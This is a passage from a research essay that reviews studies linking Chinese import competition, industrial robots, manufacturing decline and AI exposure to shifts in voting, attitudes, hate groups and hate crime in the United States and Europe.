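Imports can also grow because Americans are buying more. In a housing boom people need furniture, so Chinese imports and jobs in American furniture factories may rise together, making Chinese competition look harmless. Autor and colleagues therefore also calculate exposure from China's exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). They use this second measure as an instrument, keeping only the part of American exposure that it predicts. An American housing boom does not make Danes buy more Chinese furniture, so when sales of it rise suddenly in both countries,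 the likelier cause is that Chinese factories have become better or cheaper.

The instrument can fail in two ways. First, demand in rich countries may rise together, as it did when Spain and the United States both had housing booms, in which case the instrument still reflects some of the demand it should remove. Second, and more seriously, a town's old industries may affect its politics directly. Furniture towns may have had fewer graduates than aircraft towns and might have moved right even without Chinese competition. The instrument does not solve this problem, because it is also based on the town's industries.

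Autor and colleagues respond by comparing places with similar shares of manufacturing jobs and controlling for region, types of occupation, age, race, education and earlier presidential votes. Econometricians disagree about whether such controls are enough. Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Isaac Sorkin and Henry Swift argued in 2020 that designs of this kind usually depend on industry mix being unrelated to other causes of change. Others reply that the industry mix need not be random if import growth was close to random across many industries. The China shock covers 397 manufacturing industries, which helps that defense.

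### American elections from 2000 to 2016

Autor and colleagues report each effect as the difference between a district at the 75th percentile of exposure and one at the 25th.

Trade exposure did not affect how much cable news people watched, but between 2004 and 2012 Fox News's share of the cable news audience rose 5.2 percentage points more in heavily exposed places than in lightly exposed ones. Most of the shift had happened by 2008, and white households accounted for much of it. Only about 4% of households with a television have one of the three cable news channels on at a given moment in an election November, so the shift amounts to roughly one household in 500.

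Campaign donations moved toward both ends of the ideological spectrum. The researchers sorted donors into three groups by ideology, inferred from the candidates each donor supported. From 2002 to 2010, donations from the liberal group grew about 35% more in heavily exposed districts, and donations from the conservative group grew about 23% more. Donations from moderates showed no clear difference. By 2016, the liberal gap had reached 55%. The conservative gap was 26%, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

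By 2010, the chance of electing a Republican to the House had risen by 11.8 percentage points more in heavily exposed districts than in less exposed ones, while the Republican vote share had, if anything, fallen. Yi Che and colleagues had earlier found that exposed counties moved toward the Democrats over the same years. The two results are compatible because Republicans seem to have gained in competitive districts, where a few points decide the seat, while Democrats added votes in districts that were already safe for one party.

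The new Republican members were mostly conservatives, which in this study means that their donors placed them to the right of their party's midpoint in 2002. Their chance of winning rose by about 13 points through 2016, and most of those gains came at the expense of moderate Democrats. This change happened within lawful politics and is not extremism in Berger's sense.

The direction of the change depended on a county's racial makeup. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most voting-age residents were non-Hispanic whites. In the other counties, the chance of electing a liberal Democrat rose by 21.5 percentage points by 2016, almost entirely by displacing moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because there are far more majority-white districts and because the liberal Democrats mostly replaced members of their own party.

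Presidential elections are simpler to compare because every county chooses between the same candidates. The Republican share of the two-party vote rose by about 0.9 points more in heavily exposed counties between 2000 and 2008, and by about one point more between 2000 and 2016.

Autor and colleagues call their evidence "strong though not definitive". Most of their estimates for Republican gains are 1.6 to 2 times their standard errors, and researchers conventionally look for a ratio of about 2 before treating a result as more than chance. Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed in 2019 that the usual calculations also understate the uncertainty in shift-share studies, because towns with similar industries share other, unmeasured shocks. The estimate for liberal Democrats is more secure at 2.7 times its standard error, but it comes from fewer than 300 of the 3,772 pieces into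 which Autor and colleagues divided the country, and they warn that splitting the data by race raises the risk of a false positive. The best reason to believe in an effect is that television ratings, donations and election results, which come from separate sources, all show a shift away from the center.

### Western Europe and the Brexit vote

Most of Western Europe has more parties than the United States, so discontented voters can choose a radical-right party instead of a more conservative candidate from an established party. Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied 76 elections in fifteen countries between 1988 and 2007, when China's share of manufacturing imports rose from about 1% to about 7%. They calculated each region's exposure from its historical industries and used Chinese exports to the United States as an instrument for it. More exposed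 regions moved to the right overall and gave more votes to nationalist and radical-right parties. In a later column, they describe the effect on the radical right as "not negligible" for a group of parties that averaged 5% of the vote.

The effect may be smaller when the economy is growing. Ugolini, who uses the same instrument, estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in import exposure adds 6.3 points to the vote for protectionist right-wing parties in a country with no economic growth, but only 1.3 points when growth is about 4%. If AI displaces workers while the economy grows quickly, the political reaction might be closer to the smaller estimate.

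Colantone and Stanig also found that British regions more exposed to Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. The ballot did not ask about China, so voters hurt by Chinese competition were not choosing a direct remedy for it.

Their explanation is that governments once won support for open trade by promising welfare and other compensation to the workers it hurt. As companies and capital became more mobile, governments found it harder to raise the taxes for this, and voters stopped believing the promise. Some then turned to parties that offered protection from imports, lower taxes and a strong appeal to the nation. But Colantone, Ottaviano and Stanig (2021), in *The Backlash of Globalization*, trace a protectionist and isolationist shift across 23 democracies back to the mid-1990s, several years before China's entry into the World Trade Organization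 and the steepest part of the China shock. Chinese competition therefore probably didn't start the shift, though it may have strengthened it.

### Economic interests or group identity

The political scientist Federico Maria Ferrara analyzed surveys of 12,342 Americans taken around the presidential elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016. People in districts more exposed to import competition felt colder toward Hispanics, Muslims and gay people than people elsewhere did, and warmer toward whites and Christians. White respondents and men accounted for most of the difference. People in the more exposed districts were no more opposed to trade and no more in favor of welfare spending. This is evidence against the idea that people who lose work to imports vote out of an interest in tariffs, retraining and unemployment benefits, since that interest should also change their opinions on trade and welfare.

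Ferrara interprets this as a cultural backlash triggered by economic insecurity. Fear of competition for jobs could explain hostility to immigrants, but it hardly explains hostility to gay people or to Muslims, who were under 1% of the population. However, the surveys sampled different people each time and began after most of the shock had occurred, so they can compare places but can't show how individuals' attitudes changed. Attitudes toward these groups also differ by party, so some people may have become Republicans first and then adopted the party's attitudes.

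James Bisbee, however, found that people who lived close to businesses hurt by Chinese competition became more negative about trade as well as immigration. The Niskanen Center's *Did Chinese trade competition increase nativism and elect Trump* covers his work alongside Ferrara's. Bisbee's measure is more local than Ferrara's, which averages over a whole congressional district, and people may need to see a closed factory to connect it with imports.

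The US tariffs of 2018 and 2019 also suggest that both accounts are partly right. They did not significantly raise employment, but people in the places the tariffs were meant to protect became more favorable to tariffs and more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020 and 2024, especially where Chinese competition had been strong. Those voters had an interest in tariffs, and they still rewarded a politician who took their side even though the jobs did not come back.

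Baccini and Weymouth (2021), in *Gone For Good*, studied how manufacturing layoffs affected voting in three presidential elections. They counted layoffs whether imports or machines caused them, and compared those of white and non-white workers. White voters were more likely to support Republican challengers where layoffs were higher. In 2016, layoffs of white workers lowered the Democratic vote share, while layoffs of non-white workers raised it. Baccini and Weymouth attribute white voters' response to status threat, because factory work had been part of the standing that white Americans expected, but they did not measure that feeling directly.

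In American survey data, Cameron Ballard-Rosa, Amalie Jensen and Kenneth Scheve found that people held more authoritarian values in regions that were both heavily exposed to Chinese imports and ethnically diverse. People with these values prefer obedience, conformity and strong authority to independence. Ballard-Rosa and different co-authors found that import exposure was also associated with authoritarian values in Britain. Hogg's theory would predict this if the loss of local industry made people unsure of who they were, but Ballard-Rosa and his co-authors emphasize a formerly dominant group's loss of status.

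### Losing more than the neighbors

The clearest test of the idea that comparison matters is Jones, Owen and Sung (2024), *Relative exposure to negative economic shocks, racial animus, and voting*, published in *International Organization* in August 2026. They calculate exposure separately for white and Black workers in the same place. In their example, two counties have only textiles and services, and textile imports from China rise by 40% while services are unaffected.

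| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| White workers in textiles | 60% | 60% |
| Black workers in textiles | 10% | 60% |
| White exposure | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Black exposure | 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 | 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0 |

White workers face the same shock in both counties, but only in County A do they suffer more than their Black neighbors. Suppose each county's workforce is half white and half Black. Overall exposure is 0.14 in County A and 0.24 in County B, so the standard measure would predict a stronger political reaction in B, but Jones and colleagues predict a stronger white reaction in A. In Runciman's terms, white workers there can feel deprived on behalf of their group, even though their Black neighbors have gained nothing.

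Their results for 2000 to 2020 mostly support this. In places where the gap was one standard deviation larger, the Democratic share of the presidential vote was 2.4 points lower, controlling for overall exposure. Overall exposure by itself was associated with a lower Democratic share, but not once they controlled for the gap. White people in high-gap places also showed more anti-Black bias, both in a reaction-time test that more than a million white respondents took and in ratings of how warmly they felt toward each race. These effects were tiny, about 0.04 standard deviations. The results for bias and votes hold when Jones and colleagues use imports to the eight other rich countries as the instrument. The result for hate crimes, discussed in "From radical votes to extremist violence", does not.

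They also have a good answer to the objection that high-gap places were already becoming Republican. Places that would later have large gaps had not been moving toward the Republicans in the 1990s, and where the gap shrank between 2016 and 2020, as imports from China fell, the Democratic share rose. But the study can hardly test what happens when Black workers are more exposed than white workers, because that was true in only 10 of the 370 commuting zones in its main sample in 2008. The gap was also large across almost all of the upper Midwest, where other things may have helped Trump, and the researchers do not let local trends vary by region.

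Jones and colleagues' results agree with Ferrara's on feelings toward Black Americans when both use overall import exposure, although the two studies appear to contradict each other. Ferrara found no effect, and Jones and colleagues found that overall exposure alone has no significant effect on how warmly white people feel toward Black people compared with whites. They did find a small effect on the reaction-time test, which Ferrara did not use. The studies therefore disagree less about the facts than about which comparison people make. In Ferrara's account, a struggling community turns against outsiders in general, while in Jones and colleagues' account, white people turn against a particular group that has lost less than they have.

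### The part that politicians played

The timing suggests that losing work was not enough on its own to change votes. The China shock was almost complete by 2008, but Autor and colleagues find no Republican gain in House seats until 2010, when the Tea Party, a movement of anti-tax conservatives, brought many new candidates into Congress. The gap in exposure that Jones and colleagues measure had no significant effect on the 2008 presidential vote, but it had one in 2012 that grew in 2016 and 2020. Jones and colleagues think Republican politicians increasingly linked white voters' economic losses to race in those years, though the effects of unemployment may also have taken time to build up.

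Economic hardship can move voters left as well as right. When German imports hurt British workers around 1900, the more exposed areas turned away from the Conservatives, after the Liberals had signaled that they would support welfare reforms. In the United States, competition from Chinese imports moved majority-white counties to the right and other counties to the left. That split would be expected if hardship pushes people further into identities they already hold, as Hogg's evidence from Palestinians and Israelis suggested. The group people find at the fourth link in the chain from displacement to violence then depends heavily on who is recruiting in the area and whom they already identify with.

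### How large the effects are and who reacts

An effect of one point in a presidential election means that about one voter in a hundred voted differently because of heavy rather than light exposure. The change in the Republican share between 2000 and 2016 had a standard deviation of almost ten points across counties, so trade with China explains only a small part of where Trump gained. The usual reply is that small shifts decide close elections. In a related note, Autor and colleagues calculated that if the shock had been half the size, Hillary Clinton would have won Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency. They concede that this calculation is restrictive because it assumes that the shock influenced the election only through local votes. The result also reflects how close the election was more than how many people the shock changed.

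Most of these studies measure places, but the claim about radicalization concerns individuals. If fifty people in a town of a thousand lose their jobs and the town moves right, the fifty may have changed their votes, or their neighbors may have. Hays, Lim and Spoon conclude from earlier research that individuals hurt by globalization are no more likely than others to support right-wing populism, although exposed regions are. Colantone and Stanig's survey evidence fits this pattern, since living in an exposed region had about the same effect on service workers and public employees, whose jobs did not compete with Chinese imports, as on others. People seem to respond to the decline of the place where they live, whatever has happened to their own income.

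According to Avina (2025), researchers in this field commonly assume that the hardest-hit communities drive the backlash against globalization. Comparisons between places cannot fully test that assumption because they show only whether exposed places changed more than others. They miss any reaction shared by all places, such as one caused by people across the country seeing reports of closed factories.

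If young and mobile workers leave a town exposed to trade shocks, the remaining voters are older and probably more conservative, so the town can also move right without anyone changing their views. Relatively few workers moved away, so this can explain only part of the shift.

Studies that follow the same people over time avoid these problems. One such study, *Personal Economic Shocks and Public Opposition to Unauthorized Immigration*, tracked a large sample of Americans from 2007 to 2020 and found that people who suffered economic setbacks, especially job loss, became more opposed to unauthorized immigration. This is the most direct evidence here that displacement can change a person's political opinions, though opposing unauthorized immigration is a common and lawful view.

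Autor and colleagues suggest that trade had strong political effects because its damage was concentrated in certain towns and among less-educated men, whereas technological change has affected professionals in rich cities as well as workers in factory towns. The young people whom employers have stopped hiring for AI-exposed work are also scattered across many occupations and places. If voters react mainly to the visible decline of their community rather than to their own losses, this drop in hiring may provoke a weaker reaction than a mill closure that affects as many people.

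The political effect of a layoff may also depend on its cause. In a survey experiment with 3,500 Americans, *The source of economic shocks matters for their political outcomes* tested reactions to layoffs from offshoring, automation and ordinary bankruptcy. Respondents thought politicians had a role in preventing layoffs from offshoring and automation, but only offshoring increased their demand for leaders with authoritarian traits. The experiment measured immediate reactions to news of layoffs, and people who have been out of work for a year because of automation may react differently.

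## What robots and factory decline did to votes

European voters seem to have reacted to industrial robots (programmable machines that weld, paint or move parts) much as they did to Chinese imports. If voters react mainly to the visible decline of their town, as the trade studies suggest, robots should provoke them less, because imports often closed a factory while robots more often let it stay open with fewer people. Italo Colantone, who has studied both, told Bocconi University that firms that buy robots tend to be successful, so at least in principle they earn money that could help the people who lose out.

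### Robots and the radical right

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied how individuals voted in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They first had to work out which voters robots had hurt, and a person's present job is a poor guide to that. A welder who lost his place to a robot and now drives a delivery van would count as a driver. A school-leaver whom the car plant never hired would not count as a car worker at all. They therefore estimated what job each person would probably have held without the robots, in three steps:

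1. From data on the workforce before the robots arrived, they calculated the probability that someone of a given age, sex and education, in a given region, would work in each occupation.
2. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines can do that occupation's tasks, and added up the results.
3. They multiplied the total by the pace at which the person's country was installing robots that year.

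In an invented example, a region offers only assembly work, which scores 0.8, and office work, which scores 0.2. A man who left school at 16 has a 60% chance of assembly work, so his total is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. A woman of his age with a degree has a 10% chance, so her total is 0.26. If the country is adding two robots for every thousand workers, their exposures are 1.12 and 0.52. The shift-share measure in the trade studies would give both the same exposure.

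Voters at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the radical right than voters at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. This is a large gap, since average support for these parties in the sample was about 5%. The gap between the most and least exposed people was a little over 3 points in Lombardy in 2006 and as much as 6.5 points in the North region of France in 2002, where robots and the local mix of industries made exposure more unequal. More exposed people also had a worse view of their finances, were less likely to have a permanent contract and were less satisfied with democracy.

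The main doubt about the measure is that it is built from traits such as gender, education and region, and men without degrees in industrial regions vote for the radical right for many reasons besides robots. The estimate is convincing only if these men moved toward the radical right more in the countries and years when robots arrived faster, and if nothing else that affects votes changed at the same pace.

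The left did not gain votes from these changes, which is surprising because workers whose jobs machines could take over tend to want more redistribution. In *We Were the Robots* (2019), the same three researchers studied 14 countries from 1993 to 2016 and found that, if anything, mainstream left parties lost votes. As in the work on trade, they suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of compensation. They add that center-left parties had moderated their economic programs and come to rely on professionals, and that automation had shrunk the unionized workforce that used to tie factory workers to the left. They offered these explanations after the fact and did not test them against each other.

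### How much of Austria's far-right vote came from lost factory jobs

Between 1975 and 2020 the share of Austrians employed in manufacturing fell from 16.9% to 10.8%, while the share with any job rose from 56.8% to 66.1%. Over the same decades the Freedom Party, which its far-right wing took over in 1986, won much of the working-class vote that had gone to the Social Democrats.

Bekhtiar (2025), in *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right*, estimated how much the loss of factory jobs contributed to the far right's rise in Austria. He divided the country into 158 commuting zones and covered the eight national elections from 1995 to 2019. Between consecutive elections, he compared the percentage change in each zone's factory jobs, taken from social security records, with the percentage change in the far right's vote share. As an instrument, he used how the same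 industries fared in other European countries, which should not depend on immigration or other local changes in Austria.

Zones that lost more factory jobs moved further toward the far right. Bekhtiar calculates that the decline in manufacturing explains about 32% of the increase in far-right voting over the period, with import competition and robots contributing roughly equal parts. He compares his estimate with earlier studies of immigration in Austria and concludes that immigration contributed slightly more than the factory decline.

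The 32% needs careful interpretation because the far right's national share was lower in 2019 (about 16%), just after a corruption scandal brought down the government, than in 1995 (about 22%), yet the percentage changes between elections still average out to a rise. For instance, the collapse from 27% to 10% in 2002 counts as a fall of 63%, while the recovery from 15% to 28% in 2008 counts as a rise of 86%. Much of this movement came from the party's own quarrels and scandals. Bekhtiar removes whatever affected all zones in the same election, so the results are good evidence that places with heavier factory losses turned further right than others, but weaker evidence about how strong the Austrian far right would be if the factories had stayed.

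The finding that trade and robots contributed about equally is more relevant to a claim about AI. It suggests that the political reaction in Austria followed the loss of factory work, whether the competition came from a foreign plant or a machine.

### The people who lost jobs and the people who feared losing them

Bekhtiar's study, like most of the trade studies, compares places. The political scientist Thomas Kurer used household panels from Britain, Germany and Switzerland, which interview the same people year after year, to see which individuals change their votes. He looked at workers in routine jobs, whose tasks follow steps that a programmer could write down, such as operating a machine or processing invoices. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) summarizes his 2020 findings. Workers who had lost or left routine jobs favored left-wing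 parties and were between 6% and 15% more likely to abstain. The workers who became more likely to vote for the populist right were those who had kept their routine jobs.

The second group is much larger. In British data that Kurer analyzed with Aina Gallego, 64.5% of routine workers stayed in routine work for as long as the study followed them, and only 3.4% ended up unemployed. Routine employment shrank mostly because employers hired fewer people, as American employers seem to have done since 2022 in occupations exposed to AI.

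People who still have their jobs must be reacting to something other than a lost wage. *Status Decline and Welfare Competition Worries from an Automating World of Work* (Im, 2021) argues that routine work loses prestige when employers increasingly want other skills, even if nobody is laid off. Workers who feel they are losing status may then emphasize how they differ from people of lower status, such as the unemployed. Im found that workers at risk from automation supported rules that force unemployed people to accept worse jobs, even though those rules might one day apply to them.

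In a study included in his dissertation, Im and three co-authors used surveys from eleven Western European countries and scored each occupation from 0 to 1 for its risk of automation. An increase in risk from 0 to 0.6 was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in the probability of voting for the radical right. The relationship was clearest among people who said they were "coping" on their income, slightly weaker among those living comfortably, and absent among those who found it difficult to get by. Their interpretation is that people who are just managing have something to lose, while people already in hardship tend not to vote. They cite the 2012 French presidential election, in which Marine Le Pen won the votes of 35% of economically secure blue-collar workers and 20% of insecure ones.

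These surveys questioned each person only once, and everyone in the same broad occupation got the same risk score. Kurer's panels are stronger evidence because they show how the same person voted before and after the change. But people who leave routine jobs may already have differed from those who stay, for instance by being younger or less attached to the work.

The economist Sirus Dehdari matched Swedish layoff notices with election results and estimated that each notice to a low-skilled, native-born worker brought the radical-right Sweden Democrats between 0.17 and 0.45 extra votes. This does not necessarily contradict Kurer, because some of those votes may have come from the threatened workers Kurer identified rather than from people who had lost their jobs. Swedish employers must notify the authorities before larger layoffs, and not everybody covered by a notice loses their job. A notice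 also alarms colleagues and neighbors.

Vesper and Zacher (2026) surveyed 710 people after the 2024 elections in the eastern German states of Brandenburg, Saxony and Thuringia, where the radical-right Alternative for Germany won about three in ten votes. People who felt their jobs were insecure were not significantly more likely to support right-wing parties. However, a sample of that size would miss a modest effect, and the question covered insecurity from any cause. Job worries may also no longer distinguish radical-right voters from everyone else in places where the radical right already has this much support.

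Most of this evidence still suggests that the threat of economic loss, more than loss itself, moves votes to the right. That fits Marienthal, where the people who had lost most withdrew from politics, and Runciman's conditions, because someone who still has a job can easily imagine keeping it. It is harder to reconcile with the American panel study in which losing a job made people more opposed to unauthorized immigration. Both findings can be true, because holding an opinion takes less effort than voting, and people who have given up on elections may still have hardened their views. Election studies would miss that change, and they cannot show whether any of the people who stop voting go on to more extreme action.

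### Income or standing

Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, then political scientists at Harvard, argued in 2017 that threatened workers' worries about pay and about their place in society work together to build support for the populist right. In their account, the loss of well-paid factory jobs pushed many less-educated men into insecure work, while good jobs moved to the big cities and society came to admire knowledge and enterprise more and hard work less. These changes lowered the men's subjective social status, which made the populist right attractive to them. Gidron and Hall cite surveys from twenty rich democracies, in which people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder were more likely to support the populist right. The surveys also showed that the relative position of men without a college education had fallen in many of these countries since 1987.

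Gidron and Hall's evidence is correlational. People may rate their own status lower because they have already adopted a politics that emphasizes decline, and the surveys that show men's status falling over time sampled different men each time.

In the United States the dispute has centered on Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Diana Mutz of the University of Pennsylvania analyzed the answers of about 1,200 Americans interviewed in October 2012 and again in October 2016. She found little sign that people whose finances had worsened moved toward Trump, as they should have if hardship produced his voters. People did move toward him when they came to favor his positions on trade or to see China as a threat, and when they became more comfortable with some groups dominating others. Mutz took these changes as signs of status threat among white Americans, who would soon no longer be a majority, and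 among Americans worried about their country's place in the world. She concluded in a 2018 article that status threat, not economic hardship, explained the vote.

Stephen Morgan, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, reanalyzed Mutz's data the same year. He argued that her single-wave survey could not separate economic interests from status threat, and that the panel was consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much. Their main disagreement is about what the questions measure. Mutz counts hostility to trade with China as a worry about national standing, but a machinist in Ohio may be hostile to it because he worries about his wages. Either motive could produce the same answer on a questionnaire, so the result depends largely on how researchers classify that answer.

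Timing is also a problem for Mutz's conclusion. American unemployment fell from nearly 8% to about 5% between her two interviews, so few people in the panel had suffered a new economic setback that could have changed their vote. A steelworker whose trade had been declining since 1990 would show no change over those four years. A question about family finances would also miss the workers Kurer describes, because they had not become poorer.

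Statistical controls do not solve this problem. Suppose robots reduce a man's prospects, which lowers his standing, and his lower standing leads him to the radical right. A researcher who compares only men of equal standing will then remove part of the robots' effect. When Anelli and colleagues controlled for status threat, nativism and traditional values, robots still had an effect, which suggests that robots also work through something besides these attitudes, at least as surveys measure them. They also found that automation and the other drivers influence each other, so the total effect cannot be divided neatly between money and standing. People can react before they have lost anything, which may matter more for the claim about AI than this division does.

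### Generative AI and educated workers

So far, educated workers have not responded to AI as factory workers responded to robots. Some lean toward the populist right when they think a machine will replace them, but many of those whose work AI can do seem to expect it to help them.

The clearest evidence of a reaction comes from *Technological vulnerability among the higher-educated* (Knotz, 2025), which used an OECD survey of 27 countries from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Respondents rated how likely a robot, software, an algorithm or AI was to replace them within five years. About a third of both graduates and non-graduates thought it likely. Graduates usually support the populist right less than other people do. Their odds of supporting it were about 37% lower than non-graduates' among respondents who did not feel replaceable, but only about 20% lower among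 those who did.

Feeling replaceable made no difference among people without degrees, although earlier studies had found the strongest effects of automation in that group. This may be because those studies mostly inferred the risk from people's occupations, whereas the OECD survey asked people how they felt. The survey also asked about party support in the same interview, as many studies of the quest for significance do, so graduates who already support a party that talks of national decline may just be gloomier about their own prospects.

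Studies that score occupations for exposure to AI disagree with one another:

- Lall (2026), in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, found that workers in exposed occupations in Western Europe supported both the left and the populist right less, and the mainstream right more. He argues that they expect AI to raise their earnings and therefore see less need for redistribution.
- Knotz, in a separate paper, *The Political Effects of the AI Revolution* (2025), found lower support for the populist right where AI exposure came with complementarity, meaning that AI tends to make the worker more productive. That effect had weakened over two decades.
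- *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?* links exposure to higher support for the radical right in 26 European countries.

The exposure scores probably explain much of the disagreement, because a lawyer who expects to finish contracts in half the time is exposed in the same sense as a translator who expects to lose her clients. Views of AI are similarly divided. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI replaces workers and does economic harm, while 33.5% thought it complements workers.

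Much of the European data is also too old to measure a reaction to generative AI. The study of 26 countries used survey rounds from 2016 to 2022, so a link between exposure and voting describes how people voted when AI might later change their occupations, and many of them had not yet used it.

Evidence from American elections since ChatGPT's release links demand for AI workers to relative gains for the left. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) compared counties by the number of advertisements for AI jobs per unemployed person. Where this measure rose by one standard deviation, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024, relative to other counties. They attribute this partly to moderate voters rewarding the governing party for a strong local economy, and partly to graduates, who lean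 Democratic, moving in for the jobs.

That study covers people whom AI helped, so it cannot show how a county would vote if AI took its jobs away. The effect is also suspiciously large for a standard deviation of about 0.1% in the AI share of the job market. AI job advertisements may mark counties that were already doing well in other ways, although the result survived controls for local economic conditions. And because a Democrat was president, the result could reflect either voters rewarding the governing party or voters moving to the left.

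Young graduates who cannot get hired are the closest match to Varga's imagined 23-year-old. Inglese (2025), in *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, follows British panel members from 2017 to 2024. He predicts which jobs graduates of each subject would normally enter and measures their loss by how far vacancies for those jobs fell after ChatGPT's release. Like the method Anelli and colleagues used for robots, this counts people who never got the job. Antoniades and colleagues summarize his result as suggesting that young people's preferences may, if anything, turn left. If so, graduates would fit the pattern in the trade studies, where hardship moved people further in a direction they already leaned. Many of the places where such graduates work also lean left. According to Brookings, 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024.

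Fear of AI may also lead people to take less part in politics. LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) describes a survey of more than 37,000 people in 38 European countries, in which those who thought AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged. In one experiment in Britain and another in the United States, researchers showed some participants a future in which AI replaces workers and others a future in which it creates jobs. The first group trusted democratic institutions less and was less willing to get involved in decisions about AI. The experiments measured only immediate reactions to a scenario, but those reactions resemble the withdrawal Kurer found among people who had actually lost routine work.

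Politicians would therefore have to turn the worry into action, and a larger experiment suggests that this is difficult. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a hopeful, gloomy or balanced statement about automation and AI by an invented politician. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition on the subject. The gloomy statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. The hopeful and balanced ones cut willingness to sign by about 3 points, and overall the statements drew people away from the more one-sided petitions. In the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% went to the website and signed one.

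## From radical votes to extremist violence

Few people in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues would even sign a petition, so good evidence about votes and opinions doesn't settle whether job loss leads to violence. Some researchers have looked for that link by comparing the number of hate crimes and extremist groups in places that lost jobs and places that didn't. Others compare people who have committed extremist crimes with people who haven't.

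### Import competition and hate crime in the United States

Until 2000, the United States had to renew its low tariffs on Chinese goods every year, so companies that bought from Chinese suppliers risked a sudden increase. That year it decided to make the low tariffs permanent, and imports from China surged. In *Trade Liberalization and Racial Animus*, Ortega, Di Fruscia and Louise (2021) used this change to compare areas that faced a lot of the new competition with areas that faced little.

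Ortega and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reported anti-Black hate crimes rose from 10 to 16 per million people in exposed areas and from 8 to 11 in the others. The estimated effect of imports would be the difference between the two increases, or 3 per million. This estimate would be wrong if hate crimes had already been rising faster in the exposed areas. The researchers therefore also used an event study, which estimates the gap year by year and can show whether it opened before the policy changed.

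They found that anti-Black hate crimes and the number of active hate groups both rose in the areas most exposed to import competition. Both results held before and after the Great Recession, so the recession alone can't explain them.

Other American studies have reached different results on hate crimes. DiLorenzo (2021), in *Trade Layoffs and Hate in the United States*, compared counties from 2003 to 2017 using records from Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Counties with more of these layoffs had more hate groups but not more hate crimes. The link to hate groups was strongest where the white share of the population had recently fallen most, as status threat would predict. His measure also has a weakness, because workers must petition for the program and may do so more often where unions are strong.

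Jones and colleagues measured how much more exposed to import competition white workers were than their Black neighbors. They found that neither this gap nor overall import exposure affected anti-Black hate crimes when tested separately. When they tested both together, a gap one standard deviation larger was associated with 0.011 more hate crimes a year per 10,000 people, compared with an average of 0.071. In an area of 100,000 people, that is one more reported crime about every nine years.

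This result is fragile. It is significant only at the loosest conventional level, and it does not hold with China's exports to other rich countries as an instrument. In the same calculation, higher overall exposure went with 0.015 fewer hate crimes, so the two effects would roughly cancel in a place where both measures were one standard deviation higher. The best evidence for the result is that the gap had no effect on anti-Hispanic or anti-Asian hate crimes. If white workers resent losing more than their Black neighbors, only anti-Black crimes should increase.

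Studies of general hardship are no more consistent. *Hate Groups and Hate Crime*, an earlier American study, found weak evidence overall that hardship matters, though the evidence was somewhat stronger for hate crimes than for hate groups. It also cites research on New York City between 1987 and 1995 that found no consistent relationship between unemployment and racially motivated crime. Carr (2022) studied the weeks after a police officer murdered George Floyd, when recorded anti-Black hate crimes rose by up to 15 a day, or 259%, and anti-white ones by up to 4 a day, or 165%. He found that pandemic unemployment accounted for part of both increases. But the killing and the protests that followed triggered them, so unemployment may matter mainly when something else has already made people angry.

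### What the American counts miss

Part of the disagreement may come from the data. Over 14,000 police departments voluntarily report hate crimes to the FBI, and a department that never looks for racist motives will report none. Jones and colleagues compare each area with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between departments but not changes in how a department records hate crimes. A town that loses its factories also loses tax revenue, and a shrinking police force may record fewer hate crimes even if more take place. The error can also go the other way, since a department that starts reporting will seem to have a sudden rise in hate crimes.

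Counts of hate groups mostly come from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization. According to the reference publisher ABC-CLIO, the center listed 954 groups in 2017, 20% more than in 2014, and said this probably understated the problem because many extremists now operated mainly online. CEPR's *Does the Trump Administration Care About Hate Crimes* gives the center's 2024 count as 533, a fall of 44% in seven years, although the FBI recorded 3,004 anti-Black hate crimes that year. The fall may reflect a change in how extremists organize more than a decline in extremism. A small group can also count as much as a large one. The list is contested, and New Hampshire Public Radio reported in 2019 that three groups were suing the center for including them.

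Allowing for those problems, import competition is associated more consistently with hate groups than with hate crimes. Ortega and colleagues and DiLorenzo both found the association with hate groups, and Jones and colleagues found some evidence that anti-Black groups were more likely to be present where white workers had lost more than Black workers. These findings bear on contact with an extremist group, the fourth link in the chain from displacement to violence. The evidence on hate crimes, which bears on the fifth link, is much weaker.

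### Unemployment and right-wing crime in Germany

German police keep a central record of right-wing crimes, which gives researchers far more cases to study. Armin Falk, Andreas Kuhn and Josef Zweimüller's *Unemployment and Right-wing Extremist Crime* (2011) compares each state's unemployment with all 44,403 such crimes that police recorded between 1996 and 1999, or about 58 per state per month.

In Germany, right-wing crime was higher where unemployment was higher. The relationship was clear for nonviolent offenses, which include displaying banned Nazi symbols, but weak for violent ones. It also appeared only above a threshold, so a rise in unemployment made little difference where the rate was low.

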